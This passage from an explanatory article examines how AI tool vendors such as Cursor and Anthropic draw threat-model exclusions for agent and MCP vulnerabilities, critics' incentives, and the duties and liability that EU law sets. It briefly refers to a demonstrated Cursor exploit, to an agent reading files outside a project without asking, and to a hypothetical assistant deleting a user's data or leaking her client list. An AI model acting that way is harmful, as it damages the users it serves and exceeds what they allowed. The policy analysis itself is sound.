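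Fixes can also break things for people who were never in danger. A short list of permitted commands would stop developers from starting servers written in other languages or with their own scripts. Microsoft gave up on making UAC a security boundary for a similar reason. People notice at once when they lose a feature, but they usually never find out that a fix spared them an attack.

Weak reports take up time that engineers could spend on serious ones. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, complained on a security mailing list of a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that these models make flaws easier to find and report but haven't improved the security of the code they write at the same rate. Projects will therefore receive reports faster than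 they can deal with them. Because urgent interruptions are so disruptive, Dahlman wanted them reserved for real emergencies. A published list of exclusions helps because researchers can see what not to send.

Mindgard wondered whether bounty programmes were overloaded. That might explain why Cursor was slow to answer, but HackerOne had reproduced the bug within a day of receiving the report, so the hard part of triage was over by January.

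### Who gains from a narrow line?

Critics mainly object that vendors decide for themselves which attacks their threat models cover, and benefit from covering fewer. A vendor that excludes an attack has fewer bugs to fix, fewer bounties to pay and fewer CVE entries to explain to customers, while most of the harm falls on other people.

Suppose a fix would cost the vendor *F*, the unfixed flaw would cost users *H* on average, and the vendor would bear a share *s* of that loss through departing customers or lawsuits. The fix is worthwhile overall if *H* > *F*, but it saves the vendor money only if *sH* > *F*. If the fix costs $1 million, users stand to lose $5 million and the vendor bears 10% of the loss, the vendor would spend $1 million to save itself $500,000. A vendor can reduce *s* further by persuading customers that they were responsible for preventing the loss. OX Security calls this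 "Fault-Diversion", according to flyingpenguin.

Anthropic could believe its technical argument for an exclusion and also benefit from it, so the benefit doesn't show that the exclusion is dishonest. But it is a reason to give a vendor's opinion of its own threat model less weight than its evidence. Dahlman sympathizes with overworked maintainers but accuses many AI tool projects of "passing the buck on security", citing Cursor's statement that its agent can, by design, read files outside the project without asking.

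The critics have interests too, since they all gain if people think vendors have drawn their threat models too narrowly. OX Security announced new product features for detecting unsafe uses of stdio along with its findings, Mindgard sells security testing for AI, and the flyingpenguin post ends by promoting a competing tool. The demonstration of a calculator opening in Cursor is convincing regardless of who performed it, but OX Security's estimate of 200,000 exposed servers deserves more caution.

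Publicity can raise the vendor's share of the loss. Cursor answered in detail only after Mindgard went public, and VulnCheck could issue a CVE without Cursor's agreement. But publicity requires a researcher who finds the bug and is willing to spend seven months on it, and attackers also learn from it what to try.

### What EU law allows vendors to exclude

Two European Union laws limit how much risk a vendor can pass to its users, although neither was fully in effect in early December 2026. The first, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU, including those from American companies. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Unlike the CVE Program's definition, it doesn't mention a security policy, so a flaw can still count as a vulnerability even if the product followed its own rules.

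The Act requires makers to assess the risks of a product's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable use. The maker defines the intended purpose in its manuals and advertising, but foreseeable use also includes what people are likely to do in practice, whatever the manual recommends. Anyscale could foresee that some customers would expose Ray to the Internet, particularly after attackers had found customers who did. Cursor could certainly foresee that programmers would open projects written by strangers.

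Products must also reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and, in most cases, with secure default settings. Makers must fix vulnerabilities without delay in proportion to the risk, provide a contact address for reports, and have a policy for coordinating disclosure. Under these rules, Cursor would risk a fine as well as bad publicity if it ignored a confirmed report for months. Makers keep some discretion because the required level of security depends on their own risk assessment. Makers of most ordinary products can certify their own compliance.

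Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger this duty. An assessment attached to VulnCheck's entry for the Cursor bug records only a demonstration, so Cursor probably wouldn't have had to tell anyone even if the duty had applied in July.

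In the MCP dispute, the Act would put most of the pressure on application makers. They must take care when building other people's components, including open-source ones, into their products, so a company selling an AI tool couldn't simply blame Anthropic's kit. The kits are free, open-source code, and Anthropic handed MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. The Act gives organisations that support open-source projects in this way much lighter duties and exempts them from fines. Anthropic would have a manufacturer's full duties for a commercial product such as Claude Code.

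The second law, the new Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the maker was careless. It explicitly treats software as a product, which the 1985 directive it replaces did not. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. Users harmed by Cursor's bug in July 2026 therefore couldn't rely on it.

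A product is defective under the new directive if it doesn't provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The factors courts must consider include foreseeable use, the effects of other products likely to be connected to it, and relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to the directive's introductory text, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and some misuse is foreseeable, such as losing concentration while operating a machine. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers would make it hard for the company to argue that a careless click was unforeseeable.

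A vendor can't use its contract to exclude this liability to an injured person, and the vendor owes no less because an attacker helped cause the harm. A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A statement about shared responsibility could therefore help a vendor show what users knew, but it couldn't cancel a valid claim.

The directive covers only some kinds of loss, however. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If a defective assistant deleted the family photographs on the bookkeeper's laptop, she might recover the cost of restoring them. If it sent her client list to a stranger, she would have no claim under the directive for that loss, because she uses the list for work and it was neither destroyed nor corrupted.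 She would have to rely on her contract with the maker or on other national and EU laws.
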